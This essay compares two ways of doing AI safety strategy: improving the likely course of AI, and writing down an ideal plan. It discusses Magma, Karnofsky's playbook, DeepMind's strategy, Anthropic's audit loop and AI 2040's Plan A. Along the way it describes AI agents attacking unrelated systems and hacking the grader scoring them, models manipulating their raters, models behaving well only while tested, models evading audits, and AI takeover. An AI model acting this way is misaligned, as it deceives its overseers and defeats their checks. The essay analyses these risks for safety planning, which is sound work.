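# Improving the likely course of AI or designing an ideal plan: two ways of doing AI safety strategy

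## What will happen, what should happen, and how a plan is inferred from actions

AI safety strategy is the study of what companies, governments and researchers can do to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Much of it deals with misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a small case, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. The incident hurt nobody and cost little, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could do catastrophic damage. Takeover risk is the field's term for the probability of the most extreme case, in which AI systems seize control from humans.

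People who want to lower the risk from AI disagree about where to start. Some start with the default trajectory, which is what will probably happen with AI if no one makes an unusual effort to change it. They take most of it as given and look for marginal improvements that would make it somewhat safer. Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research took this approach in a 2023 talk. Others start with an ideal plan, which describes what the relevant actors should do, whether or not anyone expects them to do it.

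People can agree on what a proposal would achieve and still judge it differently, depending on whether they compare it with the likely course of AI or with an ideal plan. In November 2026, Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new top model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic committed itself to a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waits in a simulation of how fast AI would advance as it takes over AI research. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In the simulation, Anthropic's commitment still gains 37 days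 over the default trajectory. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, instead compares the commitment with a full stop, and likens it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Allan Dafoe made this division earlier, in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He split the field into three clusters and explained them using the example of building a new city. The "technical landscape" corresponds to facts such as the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers what developers, residents and businesses want, and how they might harm one another. "Ideal governance" is the master plan, and covers the question "What would we cooperate to build if we could?"

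Dafoe treated the clusters as compatible. He thought a clear long-term goal would help in steering away from a race, and that powerful actors would cooperate sooner if a long-term plan suited their interests. Still, ideal governance fills about four pages of the agenda, compared with nineteen on the technical landscape and fourteen on politics. The abstract of his Stanford talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, puts the available options for global governance and the question of what to work towards under one heading. His slides from a Future of Life Institute event (2019) add a fourth cluster, policy, for turning long-term goals into near-term actions. Much of the current disagreement is about how to do that, and whether anyone can do it by starting from the goal.

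### Four kinds of statement

People who argue about strategy often mistake one kind of claim for another. The simplest claims describe the present, for example that AI companies *are* using their models to build the next ones. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Forecasts are claims about the future, for example that the companies *will* hand over the rest of the research as well. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, finds it plausible that full automation would then bring exponential growth in what AI can do.

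Conditional advice has the form "if they do X, add Y", and a prescription has the form "they should do Z". In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives both. Lifland prescribes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then pushing hard for an international deal to slow down. The conditional advice is that if the negotiations fail and China's leadership seems set on racing regardless, development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

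Forecasts, prescriptions and conditional advice should be judged by different evidence. If a company does the opposite of what someone forecast, the forecast was wrong, but a prescription may still be good after a company does the opposite. Conditional advice can be sound even if its condition never comes true, and giving it does not mean approving of the condition. Lifland, for example, would clearly prefer that nobody ever needed the fallback.

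People blur these distinctions in ordinary speech. "The plan is to have AI do the alignment research", meaning the research on how to make AI systems pursue the intended goals, could be a report, a prediction or an endorsement, and listeners will hear the one they expect. Reed calls the automation of AI research both the "default story of AI progress" and the strategy of the people pursuing it. Both claims are probably true, but they are separate, because AI research could still be automated after those people changed their strategy. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a forecast about other people, and "undesirable" is a value judgment. A reader could accept the forecast and reject the judgment, as do many people who advocate a pause but doubt they will get one.

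### How to infer a de facto plan

It is easier to forecast what a company will do if you know its aims, but its public statements are not enough to establish them. People therefore try to work out its de facto plan, which is the strategy a company or community is following, inferred from its actions as well as its statements. This is similar to "revealed preference" in economics, which means inferring what shoppers value from what they buy.

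The procedure starts with the statements. The analyst sets them beside spending, product releases, and commitments kept or broken, and then asks what strategy would make sense of the whole. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, spells out that last step. It asks how likely Anthropic's record would be if its leaders cared more about winning the race than about existential risk and had to mislead their own staff about it. Then it asks how likely the same record would be if the company were truthful about itself. For two candidate strategies A and B and a record R, this is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

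P(A | R) / P(B | R) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(R | A) / P(R | B))

An action is evidence of a company's strategy only to the degree that it is more likely under one strategy than another. Suppose a company determined to win would release a new model with 95% probability, and one that wants to stay near the front for the sake of safety research would do so with 80% probability. Seeing the release then shifts the odds toward the first strategy by a factor of only about 1.2.

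Many public arguments rest on evidence of about that strength. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) contrasts the September call to slow down with the new models that OpenAI and Anthropic released around the same time. The post concludes that people should ignore whatever the labs say about risk. That conclusion is too quick, because Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and a model released within weeks of an essay was in training well before it. An older case in the post is more convincing. Amodei once said on a podcast that companies like his should not race ahead or build far bigger models than others were building, but in 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it presented as better than the leading model of the day.

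Kept promises need the same care. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, ways around a model's safeguards, that would match the efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program. To its credit, it finished in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. But a company that only wanted to win would also want safeguards that work, so this success does little to distinguish between the hypotheses. The informative commitments are those that could make a company lose its competitive position, such as Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally if necessary, which it dropped, also in February 2026.

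Another risk is that people settle on a strategy first and then interpret all evidence as supporting it. The Effective Altruism Forum post recommends that Anthropic's employees guard against this by writing down beforehand what evidence would make them leave.

### Kovarik's plan, which he does not recommend

In *My Alignment “Plan”* (2024), the researcher Vojtech Kovarik applies the method to himself. He says he has no plan for beneficial AI that he feels optimistic about, but he still chooses projects, so he asks what plan, if any, his choices would fit. He calls the answer "descriptive, rather than normative".

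The plan turns on the "sharp left turn", a sudden and extreme growth in an AI's capability, possibly until it is vastly more powerful than anything else around. It runs as follows:

- Step 0, which is optional: hope or assume that no such jump will happen, keep improving AI until it is roughly at human level, and skip to Step 3.
- Step 1: convince everybody not to build the kind of AI that could make the jump. Kovarik puts his hope in research that makes the danger vivid, such as experiments in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training. He can imagine such results winning over most policy makers, most of the public and most AI researchers, though not so many researchers that a company like Meta would run out of people to hire.
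- Step 2: use AI to automate processes that people already trust, as a calculator automates long multiplication. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and broad search fall outside this, since nobody has vetted every action they might lead to.
- Step 3: solve the problems that an automated economy creates. One of them is that humanity may gradually lose control of its future.

In a footnote, Kovarik puts the chance of a sharp left turn happening soon enough to matter anywhere between 5% and 95% depending on the day, and above 50% on most days. Yet apart from trying to dissuade people from building systems that could undergo one, his only response is to hope that somebody else solves the problem or that things happen to turn out well. Few people would write that down if they were designing a strategy from scratch, but it becomes visible when they infer their plan from what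 they actually do. Kovarik thinks the plan is not good but has no better one, and he regards describing it as the first step towards improving it.

Kovarik knows his own actions better than anyone, but he has much less evidence for his claim about other people. He suspects that many alignment researchers follow a similar plan because they lack better ideas, and that many capabilities researchers do so without having thought about it. One commenter agreed that many people follow the plan without being explicit about it, but a single comment is weak evidence. AI companies have since acted in ways that fit Step 0 far better than Steps 1 and 2. They train neural networks with reinforcement learning, which Kovarik had excluded from the trusted processes, and they now use the resulting systems to build the next generation.

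Even with the label at the top, readers moved from description to advice. Another commenter replied with a list of good things to do, including independent audits, better tests and international treaties. Kovarik answered that he had asked how to improve his steps, not how to improve alignment in general.

### CA23's account of Anthropic's strategy

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, is a much longer attempt. According to it, Anthropic's "revealed strategy" has three stages. First, the company races as fast as possible to build the most capable AI that it thinks it can control. It then pauses and burns its lead, spending its time advantage over rivals on safety work instead of further capabilities. Last, it finishes the intelligence explosion, the runaway phase in which AI improves AI, and gambles on a pivotal act, which usually means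 a decisive use of very powerful AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one.

People who are frightened of AI could want to be first so that they can pause later. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) defends using up a lead on such a pause as a fallback if the world fails to agree on a global one. He argues that the time is worth most at the last moment, because researchers can then study alignment with the help of AIs on the brink of superintelligence. CA23 grants the strategy several other merits. It is one of very few plans that anyone has laid out in full, commercial success brings influence over policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

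CA23 nevertheless calls the strategy deeply flawed, partly because, on current form, Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month to use. For comparison, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run pause of one year, more than twelve times as long, would cut the risk from around 40% to 20%.

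The evidence for this reading of the plan is much stronger for the first steps than for the last ones. The racing has the best support, some of it from inside Anthropic. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) recounts how the company first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, so the earliest part of that history must be second-hand. The later part is testimony from someone who led an infrastructure team there until about three months before writing.

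Amodei rejects the description. He writes that his "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting the market for talent and customers press rivals to copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He also concedes that this works better for the company in the lead and that being in the lead accelerates the field. This concession provides a motive for getting ahead that involves neither a later pause nor a pivotal act. Fast releases are therefore about as likely under Amodei's account as under CA23's.

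By contrast, no one has observed the pause. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, and in September he argued that an extra year or two of slower progress, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. But he meant a slowdown coordinated by companies and governments, with training still going on. The commenter who estimated the value of a one-year pause also doubted that Anthropic sees itself as heading for one. So the middle stage is an interpretation, one that would make racing sensible for people who fear what they are building. The pivotal act is more speculative still. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but someone might say that whether they were planning a decisive gamble or hoping for an ordinary balance of power.

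Perhaps no strategy explains Anthropic's actions. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that the company does not behave sensibly even by the worldview its leaders express. If they believe they cannot stop AI development and must therefore build superintelligence more safely than their competitors, So8res argues, they have a duty to do everything in their power to change those circumstances, and he does not see them doing it. An organization without a strategy still has habits and responds to pressures, and an analyst who insists on finding a plan in its actions will infer one that does not exist.

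### How the inference goes wrong

This is a bigger danger with whole industries than with single companies. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Some companies are racing to beat the competition and others to make money as fast as they can. Their separate incentives add up to a direction that none of them had to choose, though from a distance it can look like somebody's decision. If nobody could change the supposed plan simply by deciding to, it is a forecast, and there is no author to persuade.

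Public evidence also has gaps, because outsiders see the decisions that a company made but seldom the ones it considered and rejected. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might put Anthropic behind, and no press release would have revealed that. Outsiders can miss decisions that reflect well on a company, too. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and outsiders will have missed some of those occasions. Insiders don't see everything either. Zarkesh's doubts grew stronger during three months of conversations outside the company.

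An older reconstruction shows how quickly such readings can become outdated. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* focuses on research, arguing that lessons from current models would carry over, at least in part, to far more advanced ones. It adds that if language models don't lead to general AI, the research will be less useful, but the company will also have done less to speed up a dangerous race. Nothing in that argument describes a gamble. Either the company changed, as Zarkesh reports, or the two analysts inferred different plans from similar facts. Public evidence alone cannot settle which.

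The choice of baseline also matters, and it is where motivated reasoning gets in most easily. Amodei compares the world with one in which Anthropic does not exist. CA23, when listing points in Anthropic's favour, compares its models with OpenAI's. Lifland compares the current pace with the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". The 14-day wait shows how much the baseline can change the verdict. The wait gains 37 days compared with no wait, but that is at most a tenth of the extra year or two that Amodei himself named as the prize. Both comparisons are fair, so anyone who picks one after seeing the result can reach whichever verdict they like.

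### The default trajectory in December 2026

With those cautions, the likely course is that several companies compete to build the most capable AI. Second Thoughts regards the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as the pivotal one. The companies' models do a growing share of the work on their own successors, and Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026. The companies are also turning to AI for safety work. Anthropic met its red-teaming goal with an automated system, and the larger ambition is for AI to speed up alignment research, though Lifland finds the companies' plans for this "nebulous". In the United States, government oversight of the leading models, including access to them before release, is largely voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord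 on 29 September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Unless someone makes an unusual effort, the companies will probably keep automating AI research nearly as fast as competition allows and rely on the same AI systems to help make the next ones safe.

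## The case for taking the likely course as given

AI companies may well stay on their likely course whatever safety researchers recommend, and Shlegeris's 2023 talk shows one way to plan for that. He said he would blend what developers would do with what they should do, because he expected much of the right course to look obvious once powerful AI was near.

### Magma and its two risks

Shlegeris imagined a company called Magma that is close to building transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the world economy. Other developers are close too. Magma has to decide how much to use its AI. If Magma leaves it unused, somebody else's AI may cause a catastrophe, which Shlegeris called inaction risk. If Magma uses its AI as fully as it can, that AI may seize control, which he called accident risk.

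Magma could use the AI to do alignment research, review the work of other AIs, repair security holes in the world's software before a hostile system exploits them, and help governments check that nobody is training dangerous models in secret. This would make other developers' AI less of a threat, but Magma would have to rely on systems it does not fully trust.

Shlegeris limited his concern to a period that he guessed would last one or two years. AI does not matter very much at the start of this period, but by the end the economy is doubling every month or so and humans can no longer follow the decisions AIs make. He regarded everything before and after the period as something for other people to deal with.

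To work out what Magma would do by default, he asked how a developer would make as much money as possible if very powerful AI were a year away. Under his answer, the "v0" plan, the developer first trains a model on a cheap task that teaches it a lot, such as predicting the next piece of internet text. The developer then trains the model on the work customers want, with people rating its answers. OpenAI made ChatGPT this way.

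A v0 model could do well on every test and still take over. One possible reason is poor evaluation. If the model knows something about the results of its actions that the raters don't, training will reward it for manipulating them. The other is that the model behaves well only while somebody is testing it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, calls this the King Lear problem. Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have it.

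The "v1" plan includes a fix for each failure. To improve evaluation, Magma gives its raters AI assistants that help them check answers. Shlegeris thought companies would do this even if no alignment researcher had suggested it. To address the King Lear problem, Magma stages false opportunities to seize power and watches what the model does. Lear could similarly have announced the handover and waited a week before giving anything up. Magma also keeps its AI away from decisions where one bad answer would be a disaster, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons.

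Neither patch is guaranteed to work. Raters with AI assistants may still miss something that the model knows, and in theory recognising a staged opportunity is easier than building a convincing one. Shlegeris was betting that Magma could get enough work out of early AIs while they were still too erratic to keep up a long deception. He guessed that this might mean a trillion person-years of work. (He said that doing this in one year would take 12 times the world's workforce, but his figure of six billion workers implies about 170 times.) He put the overall chance of doom at about 25%, and later regretted sounding so relaxed.

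### From the patches to research priorities

Shlegeris then asked what technical research, done now, would improve Magma's plan. He was assuming that a company will end up in Magma's position, follow something like v1, and handle alignment sensibly. He was least comfortable with the last assumption. A company might ignore everything researchers had prepared for it, in which case he should perhaps have been working on making companies behave more reasonably.

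Some research was ready to use in the plan. OpenAI was training AIs to point out flaws in other AIs' answers, which is the help Magma's raters need. The King Lear problem was harder to work on because researchers had few real examples of models misbehaving in the feared way, and they needed such examples to measure whether a countermeasure worked. Shlegeris therefore wanted people to create them on purpose. He expected the simple, ad hoc tricks in academic papers to become much more useful once these examples existed, because researchers could try many tricks and keep those that worked.

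He valued two other kinds of work for what they might become. Theorists at the Alignment Research Center were looking for methods that would work however the facts about AI turned out, which would provide the guarantee that v1 lacks. He called interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, "big if true". It would help enormously if it worked, but nobody could yet have used it to align a powerful AI.

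The examples he wanted appeared fairly soon. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), an interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky describes the field as now having many well-defined projects, such as training deceptive models to study how to detect deception. This fits Shlegeris's forecast of where research would go, but it is weaker evidence that forecasting improved anyone's research. Shlegeris guessed that thinking ahead had made his own research perhaps twice as good, but said he might have done about as well by skipping it and simply trying to do good science.

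### A playbook instead of a plan

Karnofsky offers a "playbook" rather than a plan for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI. To him, the word "plan" suggests that failure is nearly certain unless several unusual things all go right, as when somebody starts a company. A playbook is a set of moves, each of which helps somewhat even if people neglect the rest. His four moves are alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and better information security. For example, even a loose voluntary standard would make it more embarrassing for a company to release a model that it cannot show to be safe. If the standard caught on, governments might copy it into law.

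Taking the likely course as given makes sense only if that course isn't almost certain to fail. Karnofsky thinks the chance of avoiding AI takeover is more than 10%, even if the fields working to prevent it stop growing and have no surprising insights. AIs of roughly human level might be easy to align, in which case aligned AIs would outnumber misaligned ones and could do much of the remaining safety work. He expects the process to look like a "dumpster fire" up close, as he thinks most successful human ventures do.

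He considers three objections: AI might outgrow its supervisors too quickly, reaching human-level ability might give AI ambitious goals of its own, or a few misaligned AIs might be able to defeat many aligned ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right, but any one of them could be enough to undermine his view. If each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, all three would be wrong only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). That is still above his 10%, so the premise holds, but by a much smaller margin than the separate estimates suggest.

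The premise matters because it determines how much a marginal improvement is worth. Karnofsky writes that humanity is not stuck at the bottom of the "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve on which the probability of success p depends on the overall quality of the effort x:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50%. At that point, increasing x by 0.1 raises the chance of success by about 2.5 percentage points. If p is 1%, the same increase adds only about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks success is that unlikely will find most marginal improvements hardly worth making and will look for something that changes the whole situation. According to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky gave about even odds of success in 2025, although he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10.

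### Nearcasting

To choose among the moves, Karnofsky uses "nearcasting". He asks what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's, for instance soon and through methods that AI companies already use. In his nearcast, Magma could delay a system by 6 to 24 months for safety's sake without a competitor releasing a similar, less safe one first. Shlegeris's talk was also a nearcast and borrowed heavily from Karnofsky's.

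A nearcast gives people a concrete case to reason about, and they can then ask how the real future is likely to differ. They can also repeat the exercise every few years and learn something from which conclusions changed. Karnofsky, for example, used to expect developers to give AIs long, open-ended assignments, such as making money, and to reward them for the result, which he thought would lead them to seek power. By July 2025 developers were getting further than he had expected with short tasks that are easy to check, and he had become less worried about that risk.

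Karnofsky also argues that preparation matters most if AI comes soon, because people will have little time to react. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions this. It distinguishes the probability of a timeline from the "leverage" people would have in it, meaning the expected impact of a given strategy if that timeline came true. A short timeline could be likely and still offer little leverage, for example because a new research programme would not finish in time. By late 2026 the dispute matters less to nearcasting than it did, because AI that transforms AI research is no longer hard to imagine.

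### Why start from the forecast?

The central argument is that an action's impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, so a safety measure should get credit for improving on the likely course even if the result is still bad. Karnofsky applies the same test to people who refuse to work at AI companies. He thinks that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away, AI progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

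Karnofsky has a conflict of interest, which he acknowledges, because he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. His July 2025 description of developers as not wanting to slow down is also less accurate now that Amodei argues for a coordinated slowdown. Even if Karnofsky is right about withdrawal, rules that bind everyone might still work, and he sees no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy.

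Another argument is that advice does no good unless somebody can use it. Karnofsky's favourite example comes from farm animal welfare. Many activists used to hand out leaflets urging people to become vegan, and hoped for an eventual ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy instead funded campaigns that asked grocers and fast-food chains to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly, sometimes after ten protesters turned up, and by Karnofsky's rough estimate at least half the pledges held. He considers it Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. It worked because the change was cheap for the companies and still made a real difference to the hens. He sees a long list of similar measures for AI, but the comparison supports only those that are cheap for AI companies. It is also limited because cage-free housing helps the hens in it regardless of how other hens are kept, while one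 careless AI developer could undo the care of the rest.

Even willing companies can find safety advice hard to follow. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that a single set of model weights has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change meant to improve safety will interfere with other constraints in ways nobody foresaw. Advice also goes out of date. Shah said that two or three years earlier, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with alignment research. Many now want to remove such material because it might teach a model how to play a malicious AI or evade its safeguards. If they are right, a company that had bound itself to the earlier advice would now be doing harm.

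Researchers can also divide the work. Shlegeris sees his own job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they end up in, while other people try to keep them out of the worst ones. This is sensible because few people are good at both machine learning and diplomacy. The two kinds of work can also support each other. Karnofsky thinks modest safety measures serve as prototypes for regulation, and that public alarm makes companies more willing to adopt them. But the arrangement fails if too many people choose the technical work and assume that others are working to prevent the worst situations.

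The last argument is that nobody should plan on an unlikely rescue. Suppose an international halt to AI development has a 10% chance of happening, and a researcher can do nothing to change that. Work that is useful only without a halt will then matter nine times out of ten. Trying to bring about an unlikely rescue can also do harm. Karnofsky recalls a short period when people in AI safety were very keen on a licensing regime for AI. He thinks that if Anthropic had campaigned for one, it would have lost credibility and got no licensing regime. The argument depends on the researcher being unable to change the odds. For somebody who could raise them from 10% to 15%, working on the halt may be better.

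### Directions of change from several baselines

People who try to improve AI's likely course still need some idea of what counts as better, and companies, governments and voters disagree about that. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) propose a way to give advice without first settling the disagreement. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities under many different ethical and political standards, rather than arguing for one standard or assuming one.

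Their worked example is economic equality. Let X be the weight a person thinks states should give to equality under present circumstances, and let Y be the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. The advice is a function f_Y(X), the weight the same person should give to equality in those circumstances. In the simplest case, the function adds a fixed amount. If that amount were 2 on a scale of 10, a libertarian who starts at 1 should move to 3, and a social democrat who starts at 6 to 8. They would still disagree about the right level, but both would have a reason to move in the same direction. The function can also be more complicated, for instance if some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others become more important.

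Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field", after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space. It is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. Otherwise it is just a lookup table, with unrelated advice for each ideology. They think patterns do exist, and list properties that superintelligence makes more important from most starting points, such as avoiding AI-induced destruction and preventing catastrophic failures of global coordination.

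Bostrom and colleagues use sets of values as baselines, whereas Shlegeris's baseline is a forecast of what a company will do. Both approaches recommend a direction of change from where somebody already stands, without specifying how far to go. Bostrom and colleagues leave the design of concrete policies to further work.

### The approach in company plans

Google DeepMind's safety strategy states openly what it takes as given. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, base it on four assumptions:

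- AI will not stop at human ability, so human overseers will need help from AI.
- Very powerful AI could arrive by 2030, so safety measures must be "anytime", meaning that developers could add them quickly to the way they already train models.
- AI that automates research could speed up progress enormously, so AI may have to take on more of the safety work.
- Abilities will not leap suddenly without a matching increase in inputs such as computing power, so developers can test their methods as they go and leave the most extreme systems for later.

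They doubt that other approaches, which might give stronger theoretical guarantees, would be ready in time. Their strategy has two lines of defence against misalignment: training the model well, and limiting the damage if the training fails. They set aside the new risks that superintelligence might bring and "structural" risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AIs and which no single developer could prevent. They treat technical work as only half of what is needed and leave the other half to governance, applying Shlegeris's division of labour to a whole company.

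The case depends most on the assumption that progress will be gradual. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he expects many problems to show up early enough for people to work on them. He also said that he finds catastrophic misalignment plausible but has seen no compelling argument that it happens by default. In remarks reproduced in the LessWrong post *rohin shah on agi safety*, he says that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and that its goal isn't "Know how to align ASI [artificial superintelligence], or else do nothing".

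In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still refer readers to the 2025 strategy for their overall vision, but they describe themselves as "fully in the midgame". Their team used to avoid working on the alignment of current Gemini models because they seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now works on them deliberately, because it thinks current models resemble the ones that will greatly speed up AI research. But Shah also told 80,000 Hours that success with today's models is little evidence about superhuman ones, whose reasoning people may be unable to follow. The two views are compatible if well-aligned near-future models help align the superhuman ones, so the strategy depends heavily on that handover of alignment work.

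Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, also from 2025, describes a plan for the systems that would take part in such a handover. Anthropic trains a model, then audits it for misalignment with many different methods. If an audit finds a warning sign, researchers look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once the warnings stop, Anthropic releases the model and keeps monitoring it. It hopes that the process ends after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which passes is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic would prefer to understand alignment thoroughly, but that could take many years, and it says it can't count on being able to wait because of competition, weak regulation and the benefits of powerful AI.

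A simple model shows when passing the audits is reassuring. Suppose each attempt at training produces an aligned model with probability a, that aligned models always pass, and that a misaligned one slips through with probability q. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is then

(1 − a)q / (a + (1 − a)q)

If audits miss one misaligned model in a hundred and half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is about 1%. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, the chance rises to about 50%. How much confidence the audits justify therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Repeatedly changing the training until the alarms stop can also select for models that evade the audits. Anthropic thinks developers with many kinds of excellent audits might repeat this loop thousands of times without much harm,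 but that with only two or three kinds, a handful of rounds could be too many. It also expects the method to start failing once AI is much better than humans at reasoning, and hopes that automated researchers will have found something better by then.

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research accepts the tightest constraints of the three. He imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to carry out his plan if it causes no more than three months' delay. He assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing, there is no major treaty, and alignment research has no big breakthrough. At a minimum, he wants the company to protect its model weights from theft and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming against the company. He hopes that this AI could then do a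 century's worth of human safety research in less than a year.

Hobbhahn sorts the necessary measures into two layers by urgency. The most urgent include close monitoring, strong security, and keeping the reasoning a model writes out before it acts (its chain of thought) honest and readable. He compares the result to a car with brakes but no seatbelts or airbags. One reader objected that a plan that assumes governments will not react leaves out the work that might make them react.

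Hobbhahn found another weakness himself. He wants developers to accept double the cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost when the stakes are high, in return for readable reasoning. But a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay that much. Anyone who takes the likely course as given has to decide which parts of it are fixed, and Hobbhahn treats the company's schedule as much harder to change than its budget. He may be partly right, since Shah and Farquhar report a tentative consensus in the industry that readable chains of thought are important, and give their own team some of the credit, though it is much easier for a company to agree on that than to double its bills.

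## The case for writing down what should happen

Hobbhahn's imagined company will accept a three-month delay for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, thinks that is far too short. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he argues that developers will probably have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design. They may also face the King Lear problem, discovering that an AI is misaligned only when it is too late to fix. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough. If he is right, a plan limited to the delay companies will accept will probably fail, and somebody needs to work out what a long enough delay would require.

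Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors tried to do this in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about a policy called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, where Shlegeris works, so people who write ideal plans sometimes work closely with people who plan around the likely course.

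### How Plan A works

In the story, AI companies are close to automating their own research by the late 2020s. After a series of alarming models, the American government concludes that it has lost control of events, and in 2029 it proposes a deal to China. China accepts, largely because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. The two countries would start by finding the chips. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Very few companies design advanced AI chips and very few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors can use sales records to find many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries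 could trace 98.5% of existing chips this way. Monitoring equipment would then show each country what the other's data centres were doing. It would take a year or two to get ready and, according to 80,000 Hours, would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

Everybody stops training new models while negotiators work out the rules. Training resumes under "total research transparency", which means companies publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but not the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* explains that a secret project could use published weights to start an intelligence explosion, and terrorists could strip out a model's safeguards.

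The rules about what companies may do result from this openness. In 2031, for example, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators are alarmed, because they can learn little from testing a model before release if it can pick up new abilities afterwards. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and both countries ban the technique.

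Research is public and its pace is limited, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want this because they fear a single winner almost as much as misaligned AI. A company with the world's only superintelligences could take over by itself.

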